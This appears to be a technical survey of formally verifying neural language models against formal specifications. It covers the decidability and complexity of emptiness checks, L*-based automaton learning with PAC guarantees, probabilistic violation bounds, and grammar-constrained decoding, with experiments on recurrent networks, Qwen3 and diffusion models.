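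That limit is still too large for an algorithm to search all the strings. For two layers of eight numbers with six bits each, it is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57 symbols. However, an algorithm can build the string one symbol at a time and store only the current state and a counter. This puts the problem in PSPACE if the number of bits is constant. For diagonal models, in which the current input controls how much of each stored number the layer keeps, the problem is PSPACE-complete with as few as six bits.

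An input to a transformer is harder to shorten because attention can reach any earlier position. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove an exponential limit on the length of the shortest accepted input for transformers with softmax or hard attention, no masking, and position encodings that repeat after a fixed period. They remove only segments whose length is a multiple of this period, so the remaining symbols keep their encodings. The emptiness problem for these transformers is in NEXPTIME. If the position encoding can be arbitrary, the problem is still decidable and is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME.

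Bergsträßer and colleagues analyse transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each position attends to one other position. If several positions tie for the top score, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. The transformers have no position encoding, but masking can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. Emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for these networks, which means that an algorithm can solve it with an exponential amount of memory, and some problems of this difficulty provably need that much.

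| Network | Assumptions | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ReLU | Unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Transformer, hard attention | Rich position encoding; unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Transformer, softmax | Two layers, no positions or masking; unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| State-space model | Unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Transformer, hard attention | Rich position encoding; at most *n* symbols | NP-complete (unary *n*), NEXPTIME-complete (binary *n*) |
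| State-space model | At most *n* symbols | NP-complete (unary *n*), in NEXPTIME (binary *n*) |
| Transformer, softmax or hard attention | Fixed precision, repeating positions, no masking | In NEXPTIME |
| Transformer, softmax or hard attention | Fixed precision, arbitrary positions, no masking | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer, unique-hard attention | Masking, no position encoding | EXPSPACE-complete |
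| Diagonal state-space model | Constant number of bits, at least six | PSPACE-complete |

The bounds for fixed-precision transformers depend on the design. The EXPSPACE lower bound requires attention that can pick out, from a given position, the most recent earlier position that matches some condition. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem drops to NEXPTIME if attention covers only earlier positions and always breaks ties in favour of the leftmost.

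The EXPSPACE upper bound comes from translating the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes strings with operators such as "since" and "until". The formula can be exponentially larger than the network, and testing whether any string satisfies it takes space polynomial in the formula's size, so the whole test takes exponential space. Such formulas define only regular languages. The search for a satisfying string can also track the state of a deterministic specification automaton, so checking a regular specification takes exponential space as well.

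It is less clear how hard the problem is for fixed-precision softmax transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that unique-hard attention is strictly more expressive than fixed-precision softmax attention, so their lower bound need not apply to softmax. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that fixed-precision transformers match a weaker logic in expressive power, one whose only temporal operator expresses that something happened earlier.

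That logic is equivalent to a restricted version of C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute by counting symbols. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP in general. If programs can count only up to a threshold, there are computable bounds on the string lengths that matter. The boundary thus lies between unlimited and limited counting, as it does for the networks themselves.

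Bergsträßer and colleagues also assume a fixed order of operations. If a deployed model's order of operations changes with the batch size, a proof for one order does not cover all of the model's outputs.

### How a small transformer can need an enormous automaton

Since a transformer with unique-hard attention recognises a regular language, one could convert it into a finite automaton and use the product construction. The automaton may be far too large. Bergsträßer and colleagues show this with a small transformer that checks a very long count. The construction begins with a string of numbered blocks:

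`0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #`

At each `#`, attention finds the previous `#`, and the network checks that the binary number has increased by one. Comparing two four-bit numbers takes only a small network, but a string must have 16 blocks to pass. With *N*-bit numbers, the network's size is polynomial in *N*, but a passing string must have 2^N blocks.

These 2^N blocks can be treated as one row of memory cells, with more rows added after it, each numbered the same way. For a given block, the network can then find the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the same cell in the previous row. This lets the network check that each row follows from the one before according to the rules of a machine with 2^N cells of memory.

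Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that uses its cells as the digits of a binary number and counts from all zeros to all ones. The machine takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and the network accepts only the complete record. With *N* = 10, the memory has 1,024 cells and the record has at least 2^1,024 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, since one can cut out the part of a run between two visits to the same state. An automaton equivalent to this transformer must therefore have more than 2^(2^N) states, which is doubly exponential in *N*. A doubly exponential number of states is always enough. Equivalent fixed-precision recurrent networks can be exponentially larger than the transformer.

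Few trained transformers are likely to contain such a counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since these might be easier to verify. Another way to avoid the long computation is to check a surrogate instead of the network.

### Context-free specifications at fixed precision

Fixed precision makes regular specifications checkable, but it does not do the same for context-free ones. A short derivation from the undecidability of universality shows why:

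1. Take a transformer that ignores its input and always outputs 1. It needs only one bit of precision, and it accepts every string.
2. Its language lies within a context-free specification exactly if the specification's grammar generates every string.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, so none can check fixed-precision transformers against all context-free specifications.

The formal definitions of these networks usually leave out the empty string, which one can test separately. The argument also applies to recurrent networks and state-space models. It requires inputs of unlimited length, because with a length limit one can test every string.

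The classical results for regular languages therefore apply to fixed-precision networks. Given an equivalent finite automaton, an algorithm can also check the network against a deterministic pushdown automaton, an unambiguous grammar or a grammar of forbidden strings. But the running time depends on the size of the network's automaton, which can be doubly exponential for a transformer.

### The size of a deployed model

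Deployed models have both fixed precision and a limited context. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 positions, so the number of full contexts is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814.

GPT-2 has a finite number of possible contexts, so every question about its behaviour on a single context is decidable. But a computer running for the age of the universe at 10^18 contexts per second would test fewer than 10^36 of them. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million positions has 10^5,000,000 full contexts.

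If the software drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one, the output can grow longer than the context window and generation can continue forever, but each step depends only on the last 1,024 tokens. With a fixed order of operations, the generator is then a finite automaton whose states are the possible contents of the window. Its output language is therefore regular, although no one could write out the automaton.

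Practical tools for verifying feed-forward networks can check whole regions of inputs together instead of testing inputs one at a time, and an annual contest compares these tools. Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that such tools still largely cannot verify transformers. The methods that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found for transformers were all incomplete, meaning they can fail to confirm a true property. If such a method is sound, its proofs are still valid.

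### Memory and tools outside the network

An agent can store information outside its context window, so a finite network can be part of a system without a fixed limit on memory. Suppose the file agent has tools that read and write the current cell of an unlimited file and move to the next or previous cell. The file can then serve as the tape of a Turing machine. A small fixed-precision network with a short context can run the machine by looking up the rule for the current state and symbol in a finite table and making the corresponding tool calls.

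Suppose the network emits `delete` without asking when the machine halts. The agent then obeys the ask rule if and only if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can check all agents of this kind. A proof that the problem is decidable for the network alone therefore does not extend to the agent. Real storage is finite, which makes the problem decidable in theory, but one gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents, too many to check one by one.

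A developer can avoid tracking the storage by checking the network's responses to any tool result, even ones that could never occur. This enlarges the language on the model side, so a pass is reliable but a violation may be a false alarm.

Suppose the rule forbids any `delete` before the first `ask`, and the agent records each permission in a file and deletes only after finding a record there. The real agent obeys the rule if nothing else can write to that file. But the enlarged language also includes runs in which the file already contains a record the agent never wrote, so the agent deletes without asking first.

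## Learning an automaton from the network and checking that

A developer who cannot analyse a network's weights can still run the network on any chosen string. A learning algorithm can use these runs to build a finite automaton that behaves like the network, and the product construction can then check the automaton against a regular specification. This check is exact, so the only remaining uncertainty is how closely the automaton matches the network.

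### Two kinds of query

The standard learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It identifies an unknown language L through two kinds of query:

- A membership query: is this string in L?
- An equivalence query: does this automaton recognise exactly L? If it does not, the answer includes a string on which the two differ.

For a recogniser, a membership query takes one run of the network. For a generator, the developer first has to fix the prompt and the decoding rule. The software then feeds in the string token by token and checks whether the decoding rule allows each token, and the end symbol after the last one.

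L* sorts strings into groups. Two strings belong to the same group if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings in L or two strings outside it. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives John Myhill and Anil Nerode's theorem that L is regular exactly when there are finitely many groups, which are then the states of the smallest automaton for L. If L is regular and every answer is correct, L* always finds this automaton. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020).

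### One round on a small example

Suppose a network controls an agent with only three actions, `ask`, `read` and `delete`. The agent never deletes without permission, but it treats a permission as valid until the next `delete`. It can therefore emit `ask read delete`, which breaks the ask rule, and the developer does not know this.

L* keeps a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each ending. At first the only ending is the empty one. Membership queries show that the agent can emit ε, `ask` and `read`, but nothing that begins with `delete`. The rows have two different patterns, so the first automaton has two states and accepts every string without a `delete`.

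This automaton satisfies the ask rule, although the network does not. The next step is to compare it with the network, and a test on `ask delete` shows that they differ: the agent can emit this string, but the automaton rejects it. The automaton has put ε and `ask` in the same state, and the ending `delete` separates them. L* adds that ending as a column and fills in the table again:

| String | With nothing added | With `delete` added | State |
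|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Yes | No | No permission |
| `read` | Yes | No | No permission |
| `ask` | Yes | Yes | Permission |
| `ask ask` | Yes | Yes | Permission |
| `ask read` | Yes | Yes | Permission |
| `ask delete` | Yes | No | No permission |
| `delete` | No | No | Failed |

The second automaton has three states, and `read` now leads from *permission* back to *permission*. The product construction shows that this automaton accepts `ask read delete`, which the specification forbids. One more membership query confirms that the network can emit this string, so the violation is real. If the network could not emit it, the string would be a counterexample to the automaton, and L* would use it to refine the table.

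### What a sampled test guarantees

The example did not show how to find `ask delete`. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that many practical systems can answer membership queries, but answering equivalence queries is almost always infeasible. For recurrent networks with unlimited precision, no algorithm can answer every equivalence query, because comparing a network with an automaton that accepts nothing is the emptiness problem, which Bollig proves undecidable.

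No algorithm can decide whether a recurrent generator with ReLU is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton, either. Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no algorithm can compute any distance between the two, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. Limiting the length of the strings makes the comparison decidable, but they prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the network's and the automaton's probabilities differ by more than a given amount on some string within the limit. Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether any string of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition in a list. The network gives all strings of the same length equal probability, while the automaton gives a string more probability for each condition it satisfies, so one can tell from the largest difference whether any string satisfies them all. The network in this proof needs only two bits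 for each weight and hidden value, so fixing the precision doesn't remove the difficulty.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaced the equivalence query with random testing. The developer chooses a probability distribution D over strings, draws a sample from it, and compares the automaton with the network on each string. Any disagreement goes back to L* as a counterexample. If there is none, the learning stops. The resulting guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC:

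With probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of D.

The number of samples must grow slightly with each test, because every additional test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the size for test number *i* as

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

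An automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of D passes a test of this size with probability at most

(1 − ε)^n(i) ≤ e^(−ε n(i)) = δ/2^i.

The terms δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to at most δ over all the tests. With ε = δ = 0.001, the first test takes about 7,600 samples and the tenth about 13,800. With ε = δ = 0.0001, the first test takes about 99,000.

δ is the risk of an unlucky sample. It doesn't measure how likely the system is to break a rule. The guarantee applies only if a test passes. If the network's language is not regular, L* may keep adding states forever, so implementations limit the number of states or the running time. A run that stops at such a limit before passing a test has no guarantee.

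### From the surrogate back to the network

Suppose the final automaton H satisfies the specification, so that L(H) ⊆ S. Any string that the network can produce and S forbids must then lie outside L(H), which makes it a disagreement between network and surrogate. Writing P for probability under D and L for the network's language, and using \ for "but not in",

P(L \ S) ≤ P(L \ L(H)) ≤ ε.

The second step holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so a successful check means that violations probably make up at most a fraction ε of D. Containment requires that there are no violations, which no finite sample can establish. In the small example, the first automaton satisfied the ask rule. If the sample had contained no string like `ask delete`, the procedure would have stopped and reported that the agent was safe.

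An example from Angluin shows how far an approximately correct answer can be from the truth. The unknown language contains one of the 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s of length *n*. Identifying it exactly, with membership queries and equivalence queries about one-string languages, can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries (about a trillion for *n* = 40). Approximate learning needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to *n*. If the right string never appears in the samples, the learner may name any other string that is also missing, because both have very little probability. A network with a single forbidden output this rare would almost certainly pass a check based on such samples.

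How much ε means in practice depends on D. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw random strings symbol by symbol, with a fixed probability of stopping at each step. Suppose the five symbols of the file agent are equally likely and the stopping probability is 0.1, so that strings have nine symbols on average. If the agent breaks the ask rule only after one particular sequence of ten actions, a random string begins with that sequence with probability

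(0.9 × 0.2)^10 ≈ 3.6 × 10^−8.

The chance that 7,600 samples include at least one such string is about 0.03%. But if those ten actions are the agent's most common routine, the violation would happen every day.

The developer can sample from the agent's real outputs instead. Then ε limits the share of ordinary runs that break the specification, but this limit doesn't cover attackers, who can supply prompts that ordinary users never would. The developer can also get such a limit without a surrogate. If about 6,900 independent runs all obey the specification, then with 99.9% confidence at most one run in a thousand breaks it. The surrogate is therefore worth building only if it helps in other ways, such as finding violations sooner or showing what they have in common.

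### Recurrent networks in 2020

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested whether it does. Their method, property-directed verification, is the loop used in the small example. It checks each new automaton against the specification before comparing it with the network, so it can find a violation while the automaton is still small and inaccurate. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) had applied a similar loop to ordinary programs.

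The experiments used 30 randomly generated automata, with up to 30 states and five symbols, and a recurrent network trained to imitate each one. Each of the 138 specifications allowed every string its original automaton accepted, plus some others, so any violation was an error in what the network had learned. The experiments compared the loop with random sampling and with a method that finishes learning the automaton before checking it, using ε = δ = 0.0005 and a ten-minute limit.

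| Method | Checks that found a violation | Average length of violation | Average time | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 111 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Learn first, then check | 30 | 7 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 11 | 21 s | 28,318 |

Checking while learning was the fastest method and produced much shorter violations than sampling. Its final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for the method that finished learning before checking. But sampling found violations in 13 more cases, so in at least 13 cases checking while learning either passed a network that broke its specification or ran out of time.

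The automaton can also show that a violation belongs to a family. In one case the loop found the violation `a b c e e`, and the automaton returned to its starting point after `a b c e`. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated `a b c e` up to 100 times, and every resulting string was also a violation. They found such patterns, which they call faulty flows, for 81 of the 109 violations. A developer can learn much more about the underlying error from such a pattern than from a random string of 111 symbols.

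They also trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The specification allowed any chain along recorded contacts, regardless of the order in which the contacts happened. The loop found a violation in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average, using automata with only two states. The approach that learns an automaton first took 656 seconds on average. Sampling was almost as fast as the loop, at 0.48 seconds, but the violations it found averaged 13 people, compared with two for the loop.

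These networks were small, and their errors were common enough for sampling to find in most cases. The experiments are good evidence that a surrogate helps to find and explain violations, but they provide little support for relying on the check when it finds no violation.

### Learned automata for Qwen3

Iturbide and colleagues also applied L* to their four Qwen3 models. (The earlier *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) had learned probabilistic automata from GPT-2.) The prompt requested a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. A filter restricted the output to a number format over an alphabet of 13 characters, whose smallest automaton has nine states. Half of each test sample came from all strings over this alphabet and half from the number format, because almost no random strings are numbers and L* learned nothing useful from random strings alone.

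Without truncation, the filtered model can produce exactly the strings in the number format, so the correct automaton is known and has nine states. With ε = δ = 0.001, L* produced automata with seven or eight states for all four models. All of them passed the sampled test, but an exact comparison showed that every one accepted strings outside the format.

These errors are compatible with the guarantee, since a missing state may affect fewer than one sampled string in a thousand. They are also the opposite of the usual worry about surrogates, because the filter ensured that the real outputs satisfied the format, but a containment check on any of these surrogates would have reported a violation. A membership query would have shown that this was a false alarm.

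Iturbide and colleagues repeated the experiment for one model, Qwen3-4B-2507, with ε = δ = 0.0001. This time the automaton had nine states and was exactly right. Learning it took 419 seconds instead of 40, and they judged this precision too time-consuming to use throughout.

The most serious failure came with the recommended settings, which truncate heavily. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, L* learned the empty language every time, and the test accepted it. The model can produce finished outputs at these settings, but so few that random numbers almost never matched one. The empty surrogate would pass any check, including "never output a number".

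Learning the set of prefixes that the model can reach avoids the empty result, because this set does not depend on the end symbol. The surrogates were still not exact. Without truncation, the correct automaton for prefixes has eight states. L* produced eight-state automata that passed the test for all four models, but all of them differed from the correct one.

A developer can detect some of these failures with little effort. Running a few real outputs through the surrogate would have exposed the empty language.

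### Learning grammars for nested outputs

A finite automaton poorly approximates a network that handles unlimited nesting. Da Silva and Yovine instead learn visibly pushdown grammars that generate only balanced strings. Their method represents each balanced string as a tree. Each `open` becomes a node with two branches, one for the contents of the pair and one for the matching `close` and everything after it. A finite automaton that reads trees can check nesting without a stack, and an extension of L* learns such automata.

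An earlier version of this method looked for disagreements by searching the hidden states of a recurrent network, so it could not handle transformers. da Silva and Yovine replace that search with a PAC test on random trees, which needs only the network's yes-or-no outputs.

In the earlier version, the software also answered "no" to any query about an unbalanced string without running the network. The grammar it learned therefore produced only balanced strings, so checking it against the nesting rule could not fail, whatever the network did.

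da Silva and Yovine added a step that runs the network on these unbalanced strings and records each one that it accepts. They call such a string a witness, because it proves that no grammar of the chosen kind describes the network. On 15 targets that really were visibly pushdown, 24,228 of these tests produced no witness, as they should.

They then tested a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, with ε = δ = 0.05. The learned grammar was exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, but the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the software tested it on. Of these, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 too many opening ones. A developer who had checked only the grammar would have wrongly concluded that the network enforced the nesting rule.

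The learning algorithm chose the strings, partly in response to earlier witnesses, so the figure of 9,535 out of 12,001 does not estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general. For the same reason, finding no witness would not put any limit on the error rate. da Silva and Yovine point out that such a limit would require a separate random sample of unbalanced strings.

### Choosing the kind of surrogate

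The developer chooses whether to learn a finite automaton, a visibly pushdown grammar or a general context-free grammar. An algorithm can check all three against any regular specification, but no algorithm can check any of the three against every context-free specification. The choice matters when the specification is visibly pushdown. An algorithm can then check any finite automaton, and any visibly pushdown grammar that splits the alphabet into calls, returns and internal symbols the same way as the specification, but no algorithm can check every context-free grammar.

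Checking a surrogate automaton can be decidable even when checking the network itself is not. The hard part is then comparing the surrogate with the network.

A simpler surrogate is easier to check but may fit the network less well. No finite automaton can match a network that accepts exactly the balanced strings, because it must err at some depth of nesting. If D rarely produces strings that deep, the automaton can still pass the test. A visibly pushdown grammar can describe the nesting exactly, and checking it is still decidable against regular specifications and against visibly pushdown ones with the same split of the alphabet. A general context-free grammar could describe more networks, but checking it against visibly pushdown specifications is undecidable.

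No option in the table helps with an arbitrary context-free specification. That check is undecidable even with an exact finite automaton for the network, so the developer has to reformulate the specification first.

### Measuring the probability of a violation

A developer who wants to know how often a system breaks a rule can sometimes add up the probabilities of its outputs without using a surrogate. Iturbide and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B, with its recommended settings and the same number filter, by exploring the tree of possible outputs level by level up to length four. When the prompt asked for a positive integer, the model produced one with probability about 0.78. Containment in "positive integers" therefore fails, with a violation rate of about 0.22, all from numbers with a decimal point.

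For a prompt requesting a number between −1 and 1, the output was in that range with probability only about 0.5, and the probability of a negative number was zero. No containment check would reveal the second failing, because a system can pass without producing everything that S allows.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one response at a time, their program resolves everything above a chosen probability in the fewest runs of the network. On a test for toxic language across five models, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts, with 4.4 times fewer runs, as a verifier that samples responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it showed that 279 of 300 prompts were risky, while random sampling showed this for only 34. On insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many risky prompts.

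Random sampling does badly here partly because this comparison requires bounds that hold with certainty. Repeated responses don't tighten such a bound, and each new response requires a full generation. A statistical test that tolerates a small risk of error would need only a few dozen samples to show that a model breaks a rule in most of its responses. Many more samples are needed when violations are rare. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in a million breaks a rule, a developer needs about three million responses without a violation.

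The same program can test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models on coding tasks and kept the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure.

Computing the exact bounds requires the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, so they do not cover a system that uses top-k or top-p. The responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and verifying one prompt took about two minutes. Verification takes longer when there are more probable beginnings, and their number grows quickly as responses get longer.

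## Enforcing the specification during generation

A developer who controls the software around a model can enforce a specification instead of checking whether the model obeys it. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would make it impossible to complete the output as an allowed string. Every finished output then satisfies the specification, whatever the network's weights. The method works for every context-free specification, including those for which no algorithm can decide containment.

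### Why each step is decidable

Containment is a statement about all outputs at once, and the usual way to check it requires the complement of the specification. A filter deals with only one partial output *u* at a time. It tests whether some allowed string begins with *u*, that is, whether

S ∩ uΣ* ≠ ∅.

The set uΣ* of all strings that begin with *u* is regular, and the filter intersects it with S itself, not with the complement of S. The product construction can therefore decide, for any context-free S, whether *u* can be extended to a string in S. Before it lets the output end, the filter also tests whether *u* is in S, which is a membership problem.

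A specification can be easy to enforce even when checking a model against it is undecidable, as the grammar E from the undecidability proof shows. E generates every string except the record of a machine's halting run, if such a run exists. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether Σ* ⊆ L(E), but a filter for L(E) is easy to run without knowing whether the machine halts. The filter never has to block an ordinary token, because every partial output has some completion in L(E), and it parses the output before allowing the end symbol. If the machine halts, the filter blocks the end symbol after exactly one string, the record of the halting run.

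### Generating from left to right

For a model that writes from left to right, the loop has five steps:

1. Start with the empty output, after checking that S contains at least one string.
2. Run the model to get a probability for each possible next token and for the end symbol.
3. Test each token *v*: does some string in S begin with *uv*? The end symbol passes only if *u* is in S.
4. Set the probability of everything that failed to zero, and divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.
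5. Draw a token and append it, then return to step 2. Stop if the draw gives the end symbol.

A variant that takes less computation draws a token first and tests only that one. If the token fails, the software removes it from the options and draws again. Existing tools differ mainly in how they represent the specification. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), Outlines uses regular expressions and the corresponding automata, while newer systems such as XGrammar use context-free grammars.

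Suppose the file agent must obey the nesting rule N and has emitted `open read close`, and the model proposes another `close`. An automaton for all strings that begin with `open read close close` has states 0 to 4. Each symbol in this prefix leads from one state to the next, and state 4 has a loop for every symbol. Some string in N begins with this prefix if and only if the marking procedure marks the triple (0, `N`, 4). The procedure marks (1, `N`, 2), because `read` leads from 1 to 2, and then (0, `N`, 3), because `open` and `close` surround that `read`. It can't mark (0, `N`, 4), because the step from 3 to 4 is a `close` with no `open` left to match, so the filter blocks the token.

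If the model proposes `ask` instead, the step from 3 to 4 reads `ask`, so the procedure marks (3, `N`, 4). It then joins this to (0, `N`, 3) and marks (0, `N`, 4), so the filter allows `ask`.

### Filling gaps in any order

Some models do not write from left to right. Code editors ask models to fill gaps in existing text, and a diffusion language model starts from a row of blank positions and fills them in any order, often several at a time. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, extended the method to both cases. They write a partial output as fixed pieces of text x₁ to xₙ with gaps between them. Its possible completions form the language

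x₁ Σ* x₂ Σ* … Σ* xₙ,

which is regular, so the same emptiness test applies. The loop changes only slightly:

1. The model proposes a token for one of the blanks.
2. The software inserts it and joins neighbouring tokens into pieces.
3. The software tests whether any completion of the result is in S.
4. If one is, the token stays. Otherwise the software removes that proposal from the model's options, and the model makes another.
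5. The loop ends when no blanks remain.

When a model fills gaps in a text, the tokens to the right of a gap matter as much as those to the left. Under the nesting rule, a left-to-right filter blocks `close` as the first token. A filter for gaps also blocks `open` in the last position, because no later token can close the file. It accepts `close` there, since an earlier gap may still receive the matching `open`.

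Mündler and colleagues run the marking procedure without writing out the product grammar, and stop as soon as it marks the start variable. The software can also build a valid completion from the rules that led to each mark. It inserts this completion if the model makes 100 unacceptable proposals or reaches the 256-token limit.

The experiments tested five infilling models on C++ programs with one to three pieces cut out, and four diffusion models on writing C++ functions, extracting information into JSON, and writing chemical structures in SMILES notation. The table gives the share of outputs that followed the grammar, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

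| Task | No filter | Filter alone | Filter with automatic completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ with one gap | 86.5–93.9% | 91.7–98.3% | 98.7–100% |
| C++ with three gaps | 22.7–36.4% | 47.7–67.8% | 83.0–96.0% |
| C++ functions, diffusion | 11.0–40.5% | 19.0–58.7% | 99.2–99.7% |
| JSON, diffusion | 22.4–77.5% | 44.9–89.0% | 100% |
| SMILES, diffusion | 58.2–73.1% | 91.3–94.9% | 99.2–100% |

Following the grammar did not make most of these outputs correct. For the diffusion model DreamCoder 7B, the share of valid C++ rose from 11.0% to 99.2%, but the share of functions passing their tests rose only from 3.7% to 5.2%. The automatic completion fixes the syntax without using the model's probabilities, so there is little reason to expect it to solve the task.

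The low starting rates also depend on how many positions the model fills per step. The diffusion models ran for 32 steps on 256 positions, so they filled eight per step. When Dream 7B filled one per step, 98.2% of its C++ was valid without the filter, and adding the filter alone did not change that figure. The filter is most useful when a developer accepts lower quality in exchange for faster generation.

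For infilling, the filter increased the median time per token by 125%. The increase was 320% for the smallest model and 20% for the largest, because the filter takes a few milliseconds per token whatever the model's size. For diffusion models, the median increase per output was 30%.

### Faster and stricter filters

A simple left-to-right filter runs a parser once for every token in the vocabulary, and current vocabularies have 100,000 tokens or more. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* removes this repetition for deterministic grammars. The paper proves that the parser stacks on which a given token is acceptable form a regular language. The software can therefore build in advance a single finite automaton that reads the current stack and ends in a state listing every acceptable token.

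With this automaton, the check takes 2 to 3 microseconds per step. LLGuidance, the fastest earlier tool in the comparison, took between 826 and 1,803 microseconds on Java and SQL, and about 72 on JSON schemas. The computation moves to the preparation, which took about a minute or less for a JSON schema but up to 80 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. A provider can prepare once for each grammar and vocabulary and share the result.

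For diffusion models, the more pressing problem is that Mündler and colleagues treat every gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. If the last of three positions already holds `close` and the model proposes `close` for the middle one, their filter accepts it because `open open close close` would be balanced. But only one position is left, and no single token can balance two `close`s.

*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by filling the blanks before the last fixed token with the model's likely guesses. This is possible because a diffusion model predicts probabilities for all blank positions at once. The software tries ten sets of guesses and accepts the proposal if an ordinary parser can extend at least one of the resulting prefixes to an allowed string. In the example, all ten sets fail, so the software rejects `close`.

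A successful guess proves that the proposal is acceptable, but an acceptable proposal can still fail all ten guesses. In a trial on partial C++ programs that had valid completions, ten guesses were enough to recognise 98.1% of them for one model and 97.3% for another. If five proposals in a row fail, the software replaces the current prefix with the last one that passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested four diffusion models on C++. Without a filter, the models produced valid code on the first attempt in 74.2–79.9% of cases. This rose to 86.1–93.8% with the filter from Mündler and colleagues and to 90.9–97.0% with the new filter. The comparison apparently leaves out automatic completion, which had brought the earlier method above 99%. With the new filter, generation took about 3% longer on JSON and about 28% longer on C++ than without a filter.

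### Rules beyond syntax

Many useful rules are not context-free, such as the rules that a program may use only variables it has declared and must not add a number to a list. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for enforcing rules of this kind. The developer supplies a grammar and one or more "pruners", functions that remove rule-breaking programs from a set. At each step, the tool builds a finite description of all programs that begin with the current text, applies the pruners, and tests whether any programs remain.

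In one paper's introductory example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2` so far. The tool blocks `+` as the next character because that would make the even number 2 part of the sum. It allows another `2` because the output can still become `1+221`, in which both numbers are odd and the total, 222, is even.

For general rules, no algorithm can decide whether a partial program has a valid completion, even when a finished program is easy to check, so pruners may be approximate. The tool remains sound because it checks every complete output against the rule before returning it. If a pruner keeps a partial program that has no valid completion, the tool wastes time and may never finish. If the pruner removes too much, valid programs become unreachable.

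This argument doesn't apply to an agent whose tool calls run as soon as it emits them, so the software has to check the sequence before each call runs. For a rule like the ask rule, the software only has to test whether the sequence so far, including the new call, obeys the rule.

Nagy and colleagues tested type checking on 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, for a total of 360 runs per model. CodeLlama-13B produced code that compiled in 259 runs without a filter and in 319 with type checking. Filtering by grammar alone reduced the number to 236, probably because the grammar covered only part of TypeScript and blocked valid code outside it. With an earlier type-checking tool that covers more of the language, the code compiled in 347 runs.

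In another test, models had to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one. The grammar was too permissive. When CodeLlama-7B began an English sentence, "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. The tool blocked such outputs because a program with undefined variables cannot be equivalent to the original.

### Tokens that do not match the grammar's symbols

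Grammars for programming languages usually describe sequences of units such as numbers, names and operators, but a model's tokens can begin or end in the middle of a unit. Matching tokens to units is harder when the text contains gaps that the model has yet to fill. In `123 □ 789`, the digits may belong to two numbers, or to a single number if the model fills the gap with `456`. If the model puts a letter directly before `789`, those digits become the end of a name.

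A filter that considers only one reading will block valid text. Mündler and colleagues build an automaton that accepts every possible reading, and check that the two halves of a split unit fit together. For instance, the keyword `while` starts with `whi` and ends with `ile`, but no text inserted between those two pieces produces `while`.

### Dead ends and length limits

An exact filter always leaves at least one token to choose from, provided that the vocabulary can spell every allowed string. Dead ends arise when another step removes all the tokens that the filter allows. In the GPT-2 example from Iturbide and colleagues, top-k sampling removes them. After `0.7`, none of the tokens that the number format allows is among the 200 most probable. Dead ends like this one caused generation to fail with a probability of about 0.434.

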